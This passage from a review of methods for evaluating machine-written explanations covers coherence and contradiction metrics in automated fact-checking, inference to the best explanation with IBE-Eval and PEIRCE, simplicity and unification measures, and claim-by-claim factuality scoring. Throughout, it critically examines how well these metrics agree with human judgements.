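The percentages for the weak and local properties are closer to people's, but similar percentages can come from different verdicts on individual explanations. People judged 65.6% of the journalists' explanations free of contradiction, and the MNLI model judged 54.8% free of it. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with these rates would still agree on 52% of explanations (0.656 × 0.548 + 0.344 × 0.452).

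A more informative test is whether the models rank the three groups of explanations as people do. On local coherence, people ranked the journalists first, but all three models ranked the health program first and the journalists second. On weak global coherence, people's figures for the best and worst groups differed by 22 points, while no model's figures differed by more than 4. One model reproduced people's ranking on this property and another reversed it. Both RoBERTa models reproduced people's ranking on strong global coherence, the property on which they supposedly did badly. But that result depends on very few texts, since 1.3% and 0.5% of the 1,183 test items are about 15 and 6 explanations.

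The human ranking is also uncertain. Each group of explanations received 125 judgements on local coherence. Even if these were all independent, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be about 6 points, which is as large as the gap between the journalists and the health program. The study is too small to show that the approximation fails, but it does not show that the approximation is reliable either.

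The annotators often disagreed. On yes-or-no questions, they agreed 62% of the time on the journalists' explanations, 53% on the general program's and 68% on the health program's. Kotonya and Toni corrected for chance with a version of kappa that treats every answer as equally likely. This gives 0.24, 0.06 and 0.36 respectively, so agreement on the general program's explanations was barely better than chance.

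The human and automatic evaluations also measured different properties. Kotonya and Toni asked annotators whether parts of the explanation agreed with each other and whether the explanation was relevant to the claim, but not whether every sentence entailed the claim. A sentence can easily be relevant to a claim without entailing it, so the gap between 76.8% and 2.7% comes mostly from this difference in what was measured.

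### Why "every sentence" is the wrong rule

If each sentence of an explanation has a 70% chance of passing a test, independently of the others, the chance that all pass is 49% for two sentences, 17% for five (0.7⁵) and 3% for ten. The score therefore drops as explanations get longer, even if the sentences are equally good. Sentences in the same explanation tend to pass or fail together, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

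Local coherence has a similar problem, which worsens faster because the number of sentence pairs grows faster than the number of sentences. Five sentences form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. If a model wrongly reports a contradiction in 5% of pairs, a perfectly consistent explanation passes 60% of the time with five sentences and only 10% of the time with ten.

Strong global coherence also has a flaw that better inference models cannot fix. Mara's income, her repayments and the bank's rule about them together entail that the bank refuses the loan, but a sentence stating only one of these does not. Even a perfect inference model would therefore classify each sentence as failing the test. The easiest way for an explanation to pass is to restate the claim, which explains nothing.

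### A second study with newer models

Zarharan and colleagues had to rebuild the three metrics because Kotonya and Toni had not released their code. With a newer inference model, 22.0% of the journalists' explanations satisfied strong global coherence, 93.0% weak global coherence and 75.2% local coherence. The higher figure for the strong property may owe more to the rebuilding than to the newer model, because the newer model and the three older ones all gave between 30% and 33% on explanations by Vicuna-13B, a language model they had trained further on PUBHEALTH.

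Five annotators then rated 52 explanations from each of ten set-ups, which took about 250 hours. The table compares strong global coherence with quality for the five set-ups in which the model received the verdict and only had to explain it. The last column gives the percentage of explanations that met all five criteria: the right verdict was clear from the text, nothing important was missing, nothing came from outside the evidence, and the text contradicted neither itself nor the evidence.

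| Model | Strong global coherence (%) | Met five human criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 1.4 | 73.1 |
| Llama-70B, no examples | 4.0 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4, with examples | 15.3 | 42.3 |
| Llama-70B, with examples | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| Vicuna-13B, further trained | 30.5 | 36.5 |

The ranking is almost exactly reversed, with a Spearman correlation of −0.90. In the five set-ups where the model also had to reach the verdict itself, the correlation is about −0.3. For individual explanations, it is close to zero in both tasks. In this study, a high score for strong global coherence did not indicate a good explanation.

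Local coherence did not match people's ratings either. Its correlation with the annotators' ratings of internal consistency, on a scale from 0 to 4, was −0.004 in one task and −0.027 in the other. But the annotators gave nearly every text full marks, which leaves little variation for any metric to predict. The scores themselves are better evidence of the mismatch. When Vicuna-13B, after its further training, produced verdict and explanation together, the annotators gave full marks to all 52 of the explanations they rated, but the metric flagged contradictions in 26% of the explanations that this set-up produced for the whole test set.

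People's judgements of contradiction vary between studies. Kotonya and Toni's annotators reported contradictions in about a third of cases for the journalists' explanations. Zarharan and colleagues' annotators, who had detailed guidelines, found almost none in the explanations they checked, though they may have missed some. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, cite psychological research showing that readers struggle to notice contradictions in unfamiliar, informative texts, especially when the conflicting passages are far apart.

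### The 2024 framework

In *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification*, Kotonya and Toni (2024) replaced their three properties with a larger set that depends on which of three kinds of structure the explanation has.

A free-form explanation is a sequence of statements, and it is coherent if no subset of them is contradictory. This is stricter than comparing pairs. Take the statements "Everyone vaccinated before June is immune", "Ana got the vaccine in May" and "Ana is not immune". Any two of them can be true together, but not all three. Checking subsets also requires many more checks, since ten statements have 45 pairs but more than a thousand subsets. The formula in the paper does not match this definition. It computes the share of subsets that contradict neither the system's verdict nor its input, which is closer to the older weak global coherence.

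A deductive explanation adds links between the statements. For the claim that a daffodil can live for more than two years, the explanation might be that daffodils are perennials and that perennials live for at least two years. The first statement leads to the second, and the second to the claim. An explanation is strongly relevant if every statement links directly to the verdict, and weakly relevant if every statement reaches it through some chain of links. The daffodil explanation is only weakly relevant, but it is not defective for that reason. Weak relevance therefore avoids the main flaw of strong global coherence. Deductive explanations should also contain no circular links or superfluous statements.

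An argumentative explanation consists of arguments that support or attack each other. An argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts the other's conclusion or one of its premises. Kotonya and Toni call such an explanation "dialectically faithful" if the balance of arguments matches the system's confidence in its verdict. When confidence is at its highest, the explanation should contain no argument for the opposite conclusion. When confidence is low, it should contain only weak arguments for the verdict, or stronger arguments against it. The arguments may have played no part in how the system reached its verdict, so this differs from faithfulness in the usual sense.

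Kotonya and Toni report no experiments with these measures. They also do not specify how to identify the links, so a person or another program has to decide which statement supports which, as with ECHO.

### Contradiction detection since then

Another approach is to train a model directly on people's judgements. Feher, Khered and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-checking Explanations with Transformers*, had 41 crowd workers label 2,621 machine-written explanations, with three workers for each. The workers agreed unanimously about self-contradiction for only 24% of explanations. Feher and colleagues discarded the workers who agreed least with the others and used ChatGPT to break ties, which left 135 explanations labelled "self-contradictory". Their best classifier reached a correlation of about 0.7 with the labels on the more objective questions, including self-contradiction.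 A classifier that always answered "no contradiction" would be right 95% of the time but score 0 on this measure. The result is promising, but the test set probably contained fewer than 30 self-contradictory explanations, and some of the labels came from ChatGPT.

An earlier model of theirs generated the sentence "This is based on military spending, not military spending." A program that compares each sentence only with the others would miss this contradiction within a single sentence.

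Language models have become much better at finding joint contradictions, which pairwise checks miss. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 sets of statements about the positions of fictional places that could not all be true. GPT-4o recognised the contradiction in 15% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58%, and o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in 99%. Every set was contradictory, so these figures do not measure false alarms. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a benchmark for models with downloadable weights, leaves open whether larger frontier models detect contradictions better, and whether models sometimes notice a contradiction in their reasoning but omit it from the answer.

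False alarms matter more in longer texts. Tan and colleagues used documents of about 38 sentences, roughly half of which contained one inconsistent sentence. A program that flags all 38 sentences always catches the inconsistent one, but under 3% of its flags are correct. They therefore score both the share of inconsistent sentences found and the share of flagged sentences that are inconsistent. In their method, a language model names the inconsistent sentences, a program deletes them, and the model searches the remaining text until it finds nothing more. The model then reviews its own list. With GPT-4o and a Llama model, this located inconsistent sentences better than other ways of prompting, but no method was clearly best at deciding whether a document contained an inconsistency. On synthetic legal documents, *LegalWiz* (2025) got the best balance between catching inconsistencies and avoiding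 false alarms by combining inference models with language models.

A pairwise check can also report a contradiction that the rest of the text resolves. "The clinic is closed on Mondays" seems to contradict "Ana got her vaccine at the clinic on Monday", until a third sentence mentions that the clinic opened specially that week. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) gives a language model two sentences that an inference model labels contradictory and asks it to write an explanation that makes them compatible. This is possible because inference models learn from people's judgements of what a sentence would normally mean, and context can change those judgements. In strict logic, no added sentence can remove a contradiction. A check for contradictions in an explanation should therefore cover the whole text.

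More recent fact-checking work has moved in that direction. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) scores how well an explanation agrees with the system's verdict, which avoids the awkward exception for false claims. On one dataset, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.78 when the method first extracted key passages from the evidence. Twelve people also ranked the explanations for consistency, but, as Sun points out, they judged consistency with the evidence, so their rankings cannot validate the score. *REFLEX* (2025) has a language model rate from 1 to 5 whether an explanation "appears valid and logical", which measures how the reasoning looks.

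Even a perfect detector of this kind would find only contradictions within the text it receives. A model may give a consistent explanation and then contradict it when answering a related question. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) looks for these contradictions by generating follow-up questions and comparing the answers with the original explanation.

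## Choosing between rival explanations by consistency and simplicity

The fact-checking metrics test one explanation at a time. Another approach is to compare rival explanations, as people do when they decide whether Cheryl is pregnant or has three separate ailments. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. According to *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of such reasoning in language models, Gilbert Harman introduced the idea in 1965 and Peter Lipton later divided it into two stages, in which people first think of a few plausible hypotheses and then accept the one that best explains the evidence.

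Lipton also distinguished "lovely" explanations, which are simple, elegant and unifying, from "likely" ones, which are probably true. Choosing the loveliest explanation leads to the truth only if lovely explanations also tend to be likely. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that the two qualities may diverge in language models' output, because training rewards text that people find compelling.

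Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) turned the second stage into a program, IBE-Eval, in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*. Like ECHO, IBE-Eval compares rival hypotheses, but users don't have to enter the links between statements because the program takes them from text written by a language model.

### One pair of rivals, four criteria

IBE-Eval works on multiple-choice questions about causes and effects. For each option, a language model writes an explanation consisting of if-then steps, the everyday assumption behind each step, and a summary. IBE-Eval then scores the explanations and picks an answer.

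Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *PEIRCE*, reused three of the four criteria and published the scores for a pair of rivals. A cat chased a bird. Was the effect that the bird flew away, or that it caught a worm? GPT-3.5 argued for each option in three steps:

- Flight: a chased bird may feel threatened, a threatened bird may try to escape, and an escaping bird may fly away.
- Worm: a chased bird may fly away, a bird that has flown away may land to look for food, and a bird that lands to look for food may catch a worm.

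Consistency here has the stricter sense, that the conclusion must follow from what the explanation states. GPT-3.5 translates the explanation into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and a solver searches for a proof. Quan and colleagues did not run this test on the cat and the bird, but it is easy to do by hand. The flight explanation becomes one fact, chased(bird), and three rules:

- threatened(X) if chased(X)
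- tries_to_escape(X) if threatened(X)
- flies_away(X) if tries_to_escape(X)

The solver starts from the conclusion, flies_away(bird), and works backwards through the rules until it reaches the fact. The worm explanation has the same structure, so it passes too.

Parsimony, or simplicity, has two measures. Proof depth is the number of rules in the proof, which is three for both explanations. Concept drift is the number of nouns in the explanation that appear in neither the premise nor the conclusion. The worm steps introduce two, "ground" and "food". The flight steps appear to introduce none, but the program reported one, perhaps by counting a verb as a noun.

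To measure coherence, the program runs a natural language inference model on the two halves of each if-then step. It subtracts the model's probability of contradiction from its probability of entailment, then averages the differences over all steps.

The uncertainty score measures hedging with words such as "may" and "probably". A model trained on people's ratings of scientific statements scores how certain each assumption and the summary sound, and the program reverses the scale so that a higher score means more uncertainty.

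| | Flight | Worm |
|---|---|---|
| Proof found (by hand) | yes | yes |
| Proof depth (by hand) | 3 | 3 |
| New nouns | 1 | 2 |
| Coherence | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| Uncertainty | 1.39 | 1.65 |

The flight explanation does better in all of the last three rows. Quan and colleagues choose by majority vote among these three criteria. IBE-Eval instead uses a weighted sum of all its scores, with weights learned from questions whose correct answers were known.

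The scores mean little in isolation. Dalal and colleagues interpret a coherence of 1 as strongly plausible and 0 as probably implausible, yet the sensible flight explanation scores only 0.06, probably because a cat chasing a bird usually makes the bird feel threatened but does not *entail* it. Scores for texts by different models are not comparable either. GPT-4o wrote longer explanations of the same two options, and its flight explanation introduced six new nouns, so GPT-3.5's worm explanation beats it on parsimony. GPT-4o's worm explanation (0.09) also beats GPT-3.5's flight explanation (0.06) on coherence.

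### Results on two sets of questions

Dalal and colleagues tested IBE-Eval on 500 questions from COPA, a set of hand-written questions about everyday causes and effects, and 500 from E-CARE, a larger set written by crowd workers. GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 wrote the explanations. The table shows how often each method picked the explanation for the correct answer, as a range across the three models. Guessing would give 50%.

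| Method | COPA (%) | E-CARE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 51–55 | 54 |
| Proof depth | 53–67 | 54–66 |
| New nouns | 58–67 | 57–66 |
| Coherence | 56–66 | 56–59 |
| Uncertainty | 61–70 | 56–60 |
| All criteria together | 70–77 | 70–74 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 47–63 | 43–61 |
| People | 91–100 | 90–92 |

With 500 questions, chance can easily move a result by four points, so consistency alone did barely better than guessing. Combining the criteria gave much better results, though still well below those of people.

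IBE-Eval's choices had a rank correlation of 0.64 with people's choices. The correlation for GPT-3.5 as a judge was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. But the people were two of the paper's authors, who knew which criteria they hoped to validate. They judged 100 pairs, or about 17 for each combination of model and question set if the pairs were evenly spread, so the 100% in the table is based on very few cases.

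The correlation is also weaker evidence about the quality of explanations than it seems. The judges saw only the two explanations, without the question, and picked the one for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A program that always chose the correct answer, without using the explanations, would therefore have matched the judges' choices just as often. IBE-Eval's weights were also fitted to correct answers. The study shows that IBE-Eval's criteria help predict which answer is right, but it does not test whether they can distinguish a good explanation of the right answer from a bad one.

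### Valid arguments for wrong answers

Checking for consistency failed to identify the right answer because the models wrote valid arguments for wrong answers about as often as for right ones. A proof shows that the conclusion follows from the steps, but a model can write whichever steps lead to its conclusion. When both explanations pass, a yes-or-no score gives them the same result and cannot be used to choose between them.

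Translating the worm explanation into Prolog makes passing even easier, because each "may" becomes a rule without exceptions, so the chase always leads to the worm. If each step instead had a 60% chance of happening given the one before, the bird would get from the chase to the worm in this way only 22% of the time (0.6³).

The solver is also lenient about wording. It treats two terms as the same if their meanings are similar enough, and accepts a proof if the product of the similarity scores exceeds 0.13. Five matches with a similarity of only 0.7 would still pass. In one of Dalal and colleagues' examples, a balloon expanded because "I blew into it". GPT-3.5 translated the conclusion as expanded_balloon(me), which applies the expansion to the speaker. The solver still found a proof because it only matches symbols.

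This test also does not detect contradictions. The translated programs contain only positive facts and rules, with no way to state that something is false, so they can never contain a contradiction.

The parsimony scores instead reflected the effort of defending a wrong answer. Explanations of wrong options had proofs that were 6% deeper on average and introduced 10% more new nouns. However, both measures reward explanations with almost no content. "If a cat chases a bird, the bird flies away" has a proof depth of 1 and no new nouns. About 2% of the explanations were of this kind, and they caused fewer than 0.1% of IBE-Eval's errors, but a model that learned to maximise the score could produce many more such explanations. The program also sets the depth to zero when it finds no proof, so an invalid explanation counts as the simplest if depth is the only measure used.

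Coherence is averaged over the steps of an explanation, so strong steps can hide a weak one. If four steps score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the mean is still 0.74, even though the argument fails if any step does. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge this problem, particularly for long explanations, and also that IBE-Eval does not check whether the steps are factually true.

### Hedging as quality or style

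Dalal and colleagues call uncertainty the strongest predictor because it was statistically significant for all three models. But by Grice's maxim of quality, a speaker with weak evidence should hedge. Deleting every "may" from the worm explanation would improve its score but make it less honest. The amount of hedging also depends on the question. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model hedged more when explaining causes than effects, possibly because an event usually has many possible causes.

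A more likely reason for the result is that the wording reflected the model's confidence in each answer. The same model wrote both explanations and then chose an answer, so it may have hedged more when arguing for the option it was less likely to choose. In that case, uncertainty in the wording measures the model's confidence, and doesn't identify the right answer when the model is confidently wrong.

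*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models labelled classroom conversations and gave reasons for their labels. The reasons for wrong labels contained more speculative language and cited what people had said less often than the reasons for correct ones. These differences were still a useful signal, but the paper warns that they may shrink as models become more fluent and their wrong explanations sound more like their right ones.

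### Repairing an explanation until it passes

Later work uses formal proof for a different purpose, to revise explanations. In PEIRCE, a language model translates an explanation into logic, and the proof assistant Isabelle looks for a proof. If Isabelle finds none, it reports where the attempt failed, and the model revises the explanation, up to ten times. Quan and colleagues report that the number of clinical explanations that passed rose from 8 to 75 with GPT-4o and from 15 to 58 with GPT-3.5.

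In one of their examples, an infant is crying in a crib. The explanation for why "a baby is unhappy" was that a crying infant can be assumed to be unhappy. It failed the proof assistant's check because nothing connected "infant" with "baby", and it passed after the model added that an infant is a type of baby. No reader needed that addition, and under Grice's maxim of quantity it should be left out.

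Revision can also make a proof trivial. One clinical explanation was meant to prove that the protein BRCA2 helps to repair double-strand breaks in DNA through a process called homologous recombination. The version that passed added a final sentence saying that BRCA2's role in this process contributes directly to repairing such breaks, which is nearly the claim itself. A model that is allowed to add premises until a proof exists can probably prove many claims, including false ones.

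*ForEx* (2026), which checks how models explain logical fallacies, separates whether a model's reasoning compiles in Lean, a proof assistant, from whether its answer matches the label people gave. Reasoning that compiles can still accompany a wrong answer.

For the remaining criteria, Quan and colleagues used GPT-4o to repeat the comparison of rival explanations, but on only 20 COPA questions, so each question accounts for five percentage points of accuracy.

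### Counting what each hypothesis explains

Counting nouns is a crude way to measure simplicity. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, instead measure how much each hypothesis explains. They give a language model facts about an invented world and some observations, and ask for hypotheses that explain the observations. Because the program that generates each puzzle contains all the logic behind it, it can prove each observation and record which hypotheses the proof uses.

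The score is the average number of times that a hypothesis appears in the proofs, divided by the same average for the simplest solution. If the hypotheses do not explain every observation, the score is 0. In an example with real animals, the simplest solution has three hypotheses: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. Each appears three times, so the average is 3. A more complex solution replaces the hypothesis about rodents with separate ones about rats and squirrels, and adds that all cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses appear 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, so the average is 2 and the score is 2/3.

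This measure penalises hypotheses that merely restate an observation, which IBE-Eval's measures reward. A model can "explain" that Amy is cute by hypothesising that Amy is cute, but that hypothesis accounts for only one observation.

Three annotators with graduate degrees in science or engineering chose the best of three candidate hypotheses for each of 100 puzzles. The highest-scoring candidate matched the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length and 33% for guessing. The annotators agreed well (a kappa of 0.75), but they had been instructed to prefer concise hypotheses that accounted for the observations. The result therefore shows that the score captures this standard, but not that people would adopt it unprompted.

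In nearly all of the easier puzzles, the newer models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, found hypotheses that explained everything. They found the simplest solution less often, and this gap grew as the puzzles became more complex. As with IBE-Eval, models produced valid explanations more easily than good ones.

The score needs a complete logical description of the world, which no ordinary explanation comes with.

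### Unification and being hard to vary

Dalal and colleagues left out two virtues, unifying power and being hard to vary, because they saw no straightforward way to compute them. An explanation has unifying power if it accounts for many kinds of facts with few assumptions. It is hard to vary if changing its details would spoil it. The explanations of the worm seem easy to vary. In GPT-3.5's explanation, the bird landed to look for food, while in GPT-4o's it stopped foraging in fright and came across a worm by accident. Both models' explanations attributed the flight to an attempt to escape a threat.

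In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) proposed formulas for consistency and simplicity as part of a framework for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms that produce a neural network's behaviour. The field needs a way to choose between rival explanations, since two teams have examined the same model on the same task and described mechanisms that could not both be right.

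One way to measure how well an explanation ties several facts together is to take the logarithm of Shogenji's coherence ratio, with every probability conditional on the explanation. This measure is called co-explanation when it is calculated for facts already observed, and unification when it is averaged over all the facts that might have been observed.

The result depends on how one states the explanation. Suppose the explanation for Cheryl's three symptoms is a theory that she has a 50% chance of being pregnant, and has all three symptoms if she is and none if she is not. Each symptom then has a probability of 0.5, and so do all three together. The ratio is 0.5 / 0.125 = 4, and the score, its base-2 logarithm, is 2. If the explanation is simply "Cheryl is pregnant", which people find very unifying, each symptom is certain, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0.

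The formula for being hard to vary subtracts the explanation's complexity from the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the observed facts. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise the result. With complexity measured in bits, an extra assumption that takes 5 bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the facts more than 32 times as probable (2⁵). This penalises assumptions that someone adds just to save a theory. But it requires both a probability for the facts and a measure of complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three candidates for the latter:

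- Parsimony is the number of things that the explanation assumes to exist.
- Conciseness is the length of its description in bits.
- Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. No general method can compute this.

The choice of simplicity measure matters for sparse autoencoders, which break down a neural network's activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers usually judge an autoencoder's simplicity by the number of active features, a form of parsimony. Ayonrinde and colleagues found that using description length instead gave a principled way to choose the total number of features and prevented the method from needlessly splitting one feature into several.

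*Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (Iser, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of minimal explanation. The first contains nothing superfluous, and the second, which is stronger, uses the fewest features possible. Suppose Mara's income and length of employment together guarantee a refusal, but neither does so alone. An explanation that cites both is minimal in the first sense. If her postcode alone also guarantees a refusal, an explanation that cites only her postcode is minimal in the stronger sense. Iser also defines generality as the number of cases in the data to which an explanation applies. Where researchers can translate a model exactly into logic, a solver can search for explanations with these properties and prove that it has found them.

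Unification probably doesn't need a score of its own. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that every unification either widens a theory's scope or reduces its assumptions, and Sun and Saparov's measure already rewards both. People may not value unification much either. Zukerman describes an experiment with explanations of a program that rates cars. One version added how widely the explanation applied, for example that the program accepts 70 of 80 cars with four doors and a large boot. Participants liked it about as much as a version that explained why a seemingly important feature had not changed the outcome.

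Ayonrinde and Jaburi did not test any of their formulas on people. They used the framework to rate four interpretability methods themselves, and favoured one called compact proofs. This method turns an explanation of a neural network into a proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher guaranteed accuracy, a proof that takes less computation, or both, so the method measures both accuracy and simplicity. At the time, nobody knew how to get useful guarantees from compact proofs for much larger networks.

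## Whether an explanation is true of the world

A program can measure internal coherence, logical consistency and simplicity from the explanation alone, but to measure factual truth it needs something to compare the explanation with. The usual method splits the text into single claims, looks for evidence on each, decides whether the evidence supports the claim, and reports the share of claims that are supported. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to FActScore, a metric Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023.

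### One explanation, claim by claim

Suppose someone asks why January is warm in Sydney and gets this answer: "January is warm in Sydney because the Earth is then closest to the Sun. It is 147 million kilometres away, compared with 152 million in July." A program checks the answer against one encyclopedia article about the seasons.

| Claim | True? | Does the article support it? |
|---|---|---|
| January is warm in Sydney | yes | yes |
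| The Earth is closest to the Sun in January | yes | yes |
| The distance is then 147 million km | yes | yes |
| The distance in July is 152 million km | yes | no, it omits this figure |
| The short distance is why January is warm in Sydney | no | no, it gives the tilt of the Earth's axis as the reason |

The score is 3/5, or 60%. The fourth claim is true but lowers the score because the program checks only whether the sources support it. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) states this convention explicitly, counting a true claim as unsupported if the document does not entail it. Adding a source that gives the July distance would raise the score to 80%.

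The score also depends on how the program splits the text. If it ignores the word "because", the fifth claim disappears and the score becomes 75%, or 100% with the extra source. The explanation is still wrong, because if distance made January warm in Sydney, it would make January warm in London too.

Language models rarely misstate a text when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 extracted claims and found one that misrepresented the original. Another 13 were unclear out of context. However, these claims came from biographies and other descriptive texts, which probably contain fewer causal links than explanations do. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a program can alter a claim as it splits the text, so that the text gets credit for a true statement it did not make.

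### Matching sentences to their sources

Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, studied the narrower question of whether explanations cite the right sources for their statements. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had investigated, such as the claim that Facebook would donate a dollar each time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 received each claim with its verdict and some numbered passages of evidence, and wrote an explanation that cited the passages. People had selected the passages in one condition, while the model selected them from a longer list in the other.

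Xing and colleagues then removed the citations of one passage from the explanation, showed annotators the passage (for example, a statement that Facebook does not base donations on shares or comments), and asked which sentences should cite it. If the annotators pick the sentences that originally cited the passage, the attribution is probably accurate. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of picked sentences that originally cited the passage with the share of originally citing sentences that annotators picked.

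Sixty-eight crowd workers took part, five for each claim. GPT-4's explanations scored highest, with an F1 of 0.63 when people selected the evidence and 0.74 when GPT-4 selected it. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.52 and Llama 2 scored 0.49 in both conditions.

Xing and colleagues also gave the task to programs and measured their agreement with people using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can compare sets of answers. GPT-4 scored 0.65, five other language models 0.51 to 0.59, and two natural language inference models 0.34 and 0.29. The inference models were given each sentence in isolation, without the context needed to interpret a phrase like "such posts". All these figures are probably too high, because they pooled the annotators' picks and treated all wrong sentences as the same. If the correct answer was sentence 9, a program that picked 7 and 9 was counted as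 agreeing perfectly with people who picked 5 and 9.

Xing and colleagues used GPT-4 as the annotator so that they could test every passage. By this measure, only 31% of GPT-4's explanations attributed everything accurately when people had selected the evidence, and 9% when GPT-4 had selected it. They concluded that evidence selected by people leads to better explanations.

That conclusion is shaky. The crowd workers' results showed the opposite (0.63 against 0.74). Xing and colleagues suggest this is because people tested only one passage per explanation. But the results from all six language models also favoured the human-selected evidence on that test, so the number of passages cannot explain the disagreement. GPT-4 also selected more passages than people did, about 5.1 per claim against 3.2, which gave its explanations more chances to fail. If every passage were equally likely to pass,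 this difference alone would lower 31% to about 15%.

The percentages also depend heavily on the annotator. For the same explanations with human-selected evidence, the share with fully accurate attribution was 66% when GPT-3.5 was the annotator and 19% when Mistral was. The ranking of the three writers was more stable, and GPT-4 usually came first.

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect attribution would not show that an explanation is true. It would not fully show that the matched passages support the explanation either. An annotator could easily match the sentence "Facebook has never donated money to anyone" to the passage about shares and comments, although that passage does not support it.

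### How accurate automatic checkers are

The main benchmark for checking claims against a given document is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 datasets labelled by people. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing gives 50%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a system that they sell on the benchmark's 29,320 test claims. It scored 79.5%, level with the best published result as of November 2026, accepting 81.9% of supported claims and catching 77.2% of unsupported ones.

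These error rates distort a truth score. If 90 of an explanation's 100 claims have support, the system would accept about 74 of them and 2 of the 10 unsupported ones, so it would report 76% instead of 90%. Two-thirds of the claims it flagged would actually have support.

Checkers with nearly the same balanced accuracy can also make different errors. In a test on 495 claims from the benchmark's development set, Do Rosario and Atef compared GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, with a much cheaper model. Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8% and the cheaper model's was 73.3%, but Astra accepted 14% of the unsupported claims as supported, while the cheaper model accepted 23%.

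Some of the remaining errors are in the benchmark's labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 items from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and found 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected the mislabelled items and removed the ambiguous ones, a specialised checker fell from second place to fifth.

Checking a claim against everything published is harder. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic checkers on research reports written by AI systems. Older claim-by-claim checkers, which match claims to snippets from web searches, were right 52.5 to 58.5% of the time. An agent that searched repeatedly and queried whole documents was right 83.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. But experts had revised the benchmark's labels after reading this agent's arguments, and those revisions may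 have favoured it.

Huang and colleagues had a good reason to let experts revise their labels. Among the claims they gave to PhD-level specialists, they included some with known answers, without identifying them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly without help, but 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing the agents' verdicts and evidence. For claims this difficult, a single expert's unaided verdict is therefore a poor standard for testing a program.

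### True statements that do not explain

Even with a perfect checker, an explanation made of true statements may not be a true explanation. Adding facts that explain nothing can raise the score. For example, adding "The Earth is a planet" and "The Earth orbits the Sun" to the Sydney answer raises its score from 60% to 71%. *Core* (2024) identifies two such tricks, stating the obvious and repeating what is most likely to be true, and proposes counting only claims that are informative and distinct. This would exclude the padding but still count informative facts that are irrelevant to the question. Readers may even like such details, as a later section describes.

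True statements can also imply a false cause. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) split summaries of novels and television episodes into events and had a language model retell them in a different order. In one story, Mike was violent towards Amy, who left him and later went out with John. The reordered version made it look as if her evening with John had provoked the violence.

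Zheng and colleagues measured how often a metric would score an accurate summary above a misleading one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time. Asking GPT-4o-mini to judge the whole text at once gave the best result, 64.2%, and newer models may do better. The team's own metric, which also checks the order of events, outperformed the other claim-by-claim methods. But checking the order would not detect the problem in the Sydney answer, which contains no events in the wrong order.

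### Omissions

Claim-by-claim scores don't measure what a text leaves out. Wanner and colleagues had a language model answer thousands of questions, then delete the most important information from each answer. One question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to, and the shortened answer described his life without mentioning the Apache. For open-ended questions, the average FActScore was 83.62% before the deletion and 83.58% after it.

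To remedy this, they have a language model use reference documents to list the facts that a good answer needs, and then count how many of the vital ones appear. For questions with a single answer, the deletions lowered this share from 52% to 27%. For open-ended questions, where it is less clear which facts are vital, the share fell from 41% to 30%. Deciding which facts are vital is harder still for explanations, because what they can leave out depends on what the reader already knows.

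An explanation can answer the question and still mislead by leaving something out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines news previews that give a false impression by omitting context. The models it tested often missed the problem because they did not compare the preview with the full context.

### Causes that no single source settles

The word "because" usually adds a claim that is harder to check than the facts it connects. A source may report that two conditions occur together without showing that one causes the other. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether the medical literature supported 17 hypotheses, such as that diabetes causes kidney disease. Four clinicians had judged 11 of the hypotheses valid and 6 invalid.

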